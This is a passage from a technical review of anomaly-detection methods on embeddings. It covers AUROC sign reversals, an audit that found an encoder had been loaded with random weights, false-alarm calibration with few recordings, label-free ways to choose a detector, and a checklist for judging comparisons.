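| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

Direction instability is the share of held-out classes whose AUROC is not on the more common side of 0.5. An AUROC close to 0.5 counts as being on neither side.

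On the CIFAR-10 codes, half the AUROCs were below 0.5 and very few were close to it, so most of the reversals were not just noise around chance. Changing the sign of the score would improve detection for half the classes and worsen it for the other half. On Imagenette, a third or more of the AUROCs were close to 0.5, so many of the reversals there may only reflect weak detection.

Ascárate and colleagues argue that a better detector might put the anomalies on the right side by exploiting quirks of one split, without learning a general notion of what is unusual. That is possible, but the overlap depends on the representation as well as the dataset, and they didn't test a pretrained encoder. Bergman and colleagues' kNN detector averaged 0.717 on the same kind of CIFAR-10 test with a frozen ResNet, so a good encoder seems to remove some of the overlap.

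Leakage is also a fairly coarse diagnostic. It separated the easy dataset from the two hard ones but didn't predict smaller differences. For example, the Fashion-MNIST codes had slightly lower leakage than the pixels but many more reversed AUROCs. Average leakage can also hide one badly overlapping pair of classes, so the leakage of the held-out class alone is worth checking. Even with zero leakage, a tight class at the centre of all the others could still get the lowest Mahalanobis scores.

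### Checking which encoder produced the embeddings

Sometimes the encoder named in a comparison is not the one tested. In a study of vibration recordings, Sánchez Andreu apparently mistook random weights for those of a gravitational-wave encoder.

The audit began with the file of trained weights, where the weights were stored inside a larger dictionary. Passing the whole dictionary to the loading function with strict checking turned off left 311 of the network's entries unfilled, but passing only the inner part filled every entry. An old log lists 309 missing entries, which suggests that the original run also loaded the whole dictionary.

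The embeddings supported the same conclusion. Their median length was about 4 × 10⁻¹², and newly initialised copies of the network produced lengths of the same order. The correctly loaded network gave lengths near 7 even for blank inputs. A second stored set of near-zero embeddings gave almost the same AUROC on the same recordings, 0.981 against 0.982. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the original script is lost.

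A baseline using only the signal's average strength reached an AUROC of 0.913 on those recordings, compared with 0.652 for the encoder trained on ordinary photographs. On another run, ten basic signal statistics scored slightly higher than the random encoder (0.716 against 0.702), though the difference was within the margin of error.

### Why 120 recordings cannot guarantee a 0.1% false-alarm rate

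In the original comparison, Sánchez Andreu also claimed that both encoders had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because he had set each threshold at the 0.999 quantile of 3,720 scores. On later normal recordings, the random encoder's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6% across three machine runs, and the photograph encoder's ranged from 2.1% to 4.6%.

The 3,720 scores came from only 120 recordings, each cut into 31 overlapping windows. Windows from the same recording tend to have similar scores, so they carry much less information than 3,720 independent scores would. If the user scores each recording by its highest-scoring window, a new exchangeable recording exceeds all 120 with probability 1/121, or about 0.8%, as with conformal p-values. Even a threshold at the highest reference score therefore can't guarantee a rate of 0.1%. The rate for windows can also be as high as 0.8% if every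 window in an unusual recording crosses the threshold.

The small number of recordings doesn't fully explain a rate of 16.6%. The detector was fitted on the same 120 recordings, which makes their scores too low. They also came from early in the machine's life, so later normal recordings may have differed.

One headline figure, the ratio of late-life to normal windows that crossed the threshold, was especially fragile. It was 859.5, based on 3,438 late-life windows and only four normal ones. If two more normal windows had crossed, the ratio would have been 573.

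However, the random encoder kept its advantage in a fairer comparison, in which Sánchez Andreu reset the thresholds so that each method flagged about 0.1% of the later normal windows. On the run with the highest ratio, the random encoder flagged 49% of late-life windows, the ten signal statistics 37%, and the photograph encoder 0.5%. The 95% interval for the random encoder was 42% to 55%, calculated by resampling whole recordings instead of single windows to account for the overlap between windows. The study covers only three machine runs.

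In another test, on bearings that ran until they failed, the reference period ended at 20% of each bearing's lifetime, a point nobody knows in advance. Nearly all the alarms came within a minute of that point, so the reported median warning of 190 minutes mostly measured how long the bearings had left to run. With a reference period of fixed length, the encoder gave useful warnings for six of nine bearings, a median of 1.5 minutes before failure. The ten signal statistics gave useful warnings for all nine, a median of 74 minutes before failure.

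### Ways to choose without anomalies

A user with no anomalies can't run any of these comparisons on their own data. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) calls model selection without labels an open problem. The available methods all rely on an assumption in place of the missing anomalies.

#### Use a fixed default

Relying on a default means assuming that the new data resembles the data on which the default did well. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared 297 combinations of detector and settings on 39 datasets. It measured average precision, which is higher when anomalies rank near the top. A combination picked at random averaged 0.342, and an isolation forest with random settings averaged 0.399. None of the label-free selection methods tested was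 significantly better than that isolation forest.

This supports using a default detector, but not necessarily the isolation forest. Ma and colleagues' data was mostly unlike embeddings, they fitted the detectors on data that contained the anomalies, and their candidates didn't include the Mahalanobis distance. On clean text embeddings, the isolation forest did worst of the four detectors in Text-ADBench. Even in Ma and colleagues' tests, another type of detector beat it on 28 of the 39 datasets. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) conjectures that recommended settings generally reflect the datasets used in the papers that recommend them.

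#### Prefer stable scores

The user can fit each detector on several random halves of the reference set and check whether it ranks held-out ID inputs in a similar order each time. A ranking that changes a lot between fits is a useful warning. Stability is only weak evidence that a detector is good, because one that scored every embedding by its first coordinate would be perfectly stable but probably useless.

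Ma and colleagues tested a related method that favours settings whose rankings agree with those of other settings. The models it selected had an average precision of 0.379 to 0.384, better than random choice. Choosing the model that agreed most with the whole pool gave 0.395 to 0.404. But 81 of the 297 candidates were isolation forests, so agreement with the pool partly meant agreement with isolation forests.

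#### Make synthetic anomalies

Another approach is to generate artificial anomalies and choose the detector that best separates them from held-out ID data. This works only if a detector's success on the artificial anomalies predicts its success on real ones.

Wilkinghoff and Tan tested this on machine recordings, with 208 combinations of frozen audio encoder and pooling rule. They scored each combination with kNN and with a version that divides the distance by a local distance scale, an idea similar to LOF. Instead of measuring AUROC on the artificial anomalies, they mostly used a lower bound on it:

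AUROC ≥ g²/(v_ID + v_OOD + g²),

where g is the positive gap between the mean log-scores of the two groups and the v terms are the variances. With a gap of 3 and variances of 1, the bound is 0.82, while the true value for Gaussian scores is 0.98. The bound is loose, but it can still rank candidates when many of them separate the artificial anomalies perfectly and tie at an AUROC of 1.

The table shows how many percentage points of AUROC each selection method lost compared with the best of the 208 combinations, averaged over the evaluation tasks:

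| Selection method | kNN | Locally scaled kNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Best on related machines with labelled anomalies | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lowest variance of normal log-scores | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian synthetic anomalies | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Stitched recordings | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Normal recordings with a different attribute | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The "shuffled coordinates" method builds each artificial embedding before pooling, taking its values independently from different normal embeddings. It needs no extra labels and worked well with the locally scaled score. Stitching together parts of different recordings was no better than random choice for kNN. Normal recordings made under different operating conditions worked well with both scores, but they require labels for those conditions.

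These results concern the choice of encoder and pooling. Choosing between detectors may be harder, because each kind of artificial anomaly favours a particular detector, and the user would mostly be choosing the one that suits the artificial anomalies. For example, shuffling each coordinate's values across embeddings keeps the coordinate's usual range but destroys its correlations with the others, which should favour the Mahalanobis distance and make the isolation forest look poor.

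Wilkinghoff and Tan tested whether their methods could choose between the two scores. The shuffled-coordinate method picked the better score in 66% of evaluation cases. Always choosing the locally scaled score would have been right about six percentage points more often, and they recommend it as a default instead.

#### Borrow results from past datasets

A user with labelled anomalies from similar tasks can choose the detector that worked best on those tasks, assuming that the detectors rank similarly on the new task. In the table above, choosing the detector by its results on related machines cut the average loss from 8.0 points to under 5.

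The evidence is mixed for less closely related data. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) uses results from past datasets to choose settings, and reports average improvements of 58% over default LOF and 66% over default isolation forest. *UniOD* (2025) reports that settings tuned on past datasets helped kNN, LOF and the one-class SVM but slightly hurt some other detectors, perhaps because the old and new datasets differed too much.

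Xiao and Fan found that Text-ADBench results have a simple structure. For each dataset, they arranged the AUROCs in a table with 33 embeddings as rows and ten detectors as columns. Singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying one number per embedding by one number per detector. The singular values are the sizes of these patterns, and on most datasets the two largest made up more than 90% of the total.

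That is weaker evidence of predictability than it sounds. If every AUROC in the table were 0.75 plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the differences between detectors would be completely unpredictable. The first two singular values would still make up about 92% of the total, because the first pattern mostly captures the common level of 0.75.

Xiao and Fan's prediction method also needs some measured AUROCs from the same dataset, which require labelled anomalies. It saves computing time, taking about 2 seconds on one dataset where the full evaluation took 85 minutes. With 70% of the results hidden, its average error was between 5% and 15%, depending on the dataset.

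#### Average the rankings

The user can also average each input's percentile across several detectors instead of choosing one. This assumes that most of the detectors work and that they make partly different mistakes.

Suppose five detectors each have an AUROC of 0.80, and their scores are Gaussian with a pairwise correlation of 0.7 on both ID and OOD inputs. Averaging their standardised scores gives an AUROC of about 0.83, and averaging percentiles should give a similar result. If two of the five instead perform at chance, the AUROC of the averaged score falls to about 0.72. That is worse than any one of the three good detectors, but better than picking one of the five at random, which would give 0.68 on average.

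In Ma and colleagues' tests, combining the rankings was not significantly better than selecting a single model. Averaging therefore mainly protects against a bad choice, and it requires running every detector.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Clean fit: check whether the reference set contained anomalies, which tend to hurt kNN and LOF most.
- Equal tuning effort: each detector should get a similar search that includes its default settings, and the same selection rule. Find out whether that rule used test anomalies.
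- Same preparation: all detectors should receive the same embeddings and transforms, or each should get the same choice of transforms.
- Encoder check: look for a test with random weights and a simple baseline that uses no encoder.
- Seeds: methods with random elements need several runs, with the spread reported.
- Sign check: an AUROC far below 0.5 needs an explanation, such as a reversed score or an anomaly class that overlaps the normal data.
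- Intervals: these should reflect the limited numbers of both ID and OOD examples. Resampling should keep together all the data from one recording, patient or video.
- Realistic rarity: look for precision or the number of false alarms at the rate of anomalies expected in use.

All of this assumes that nobody has chosen the inputs to defeat the detector.
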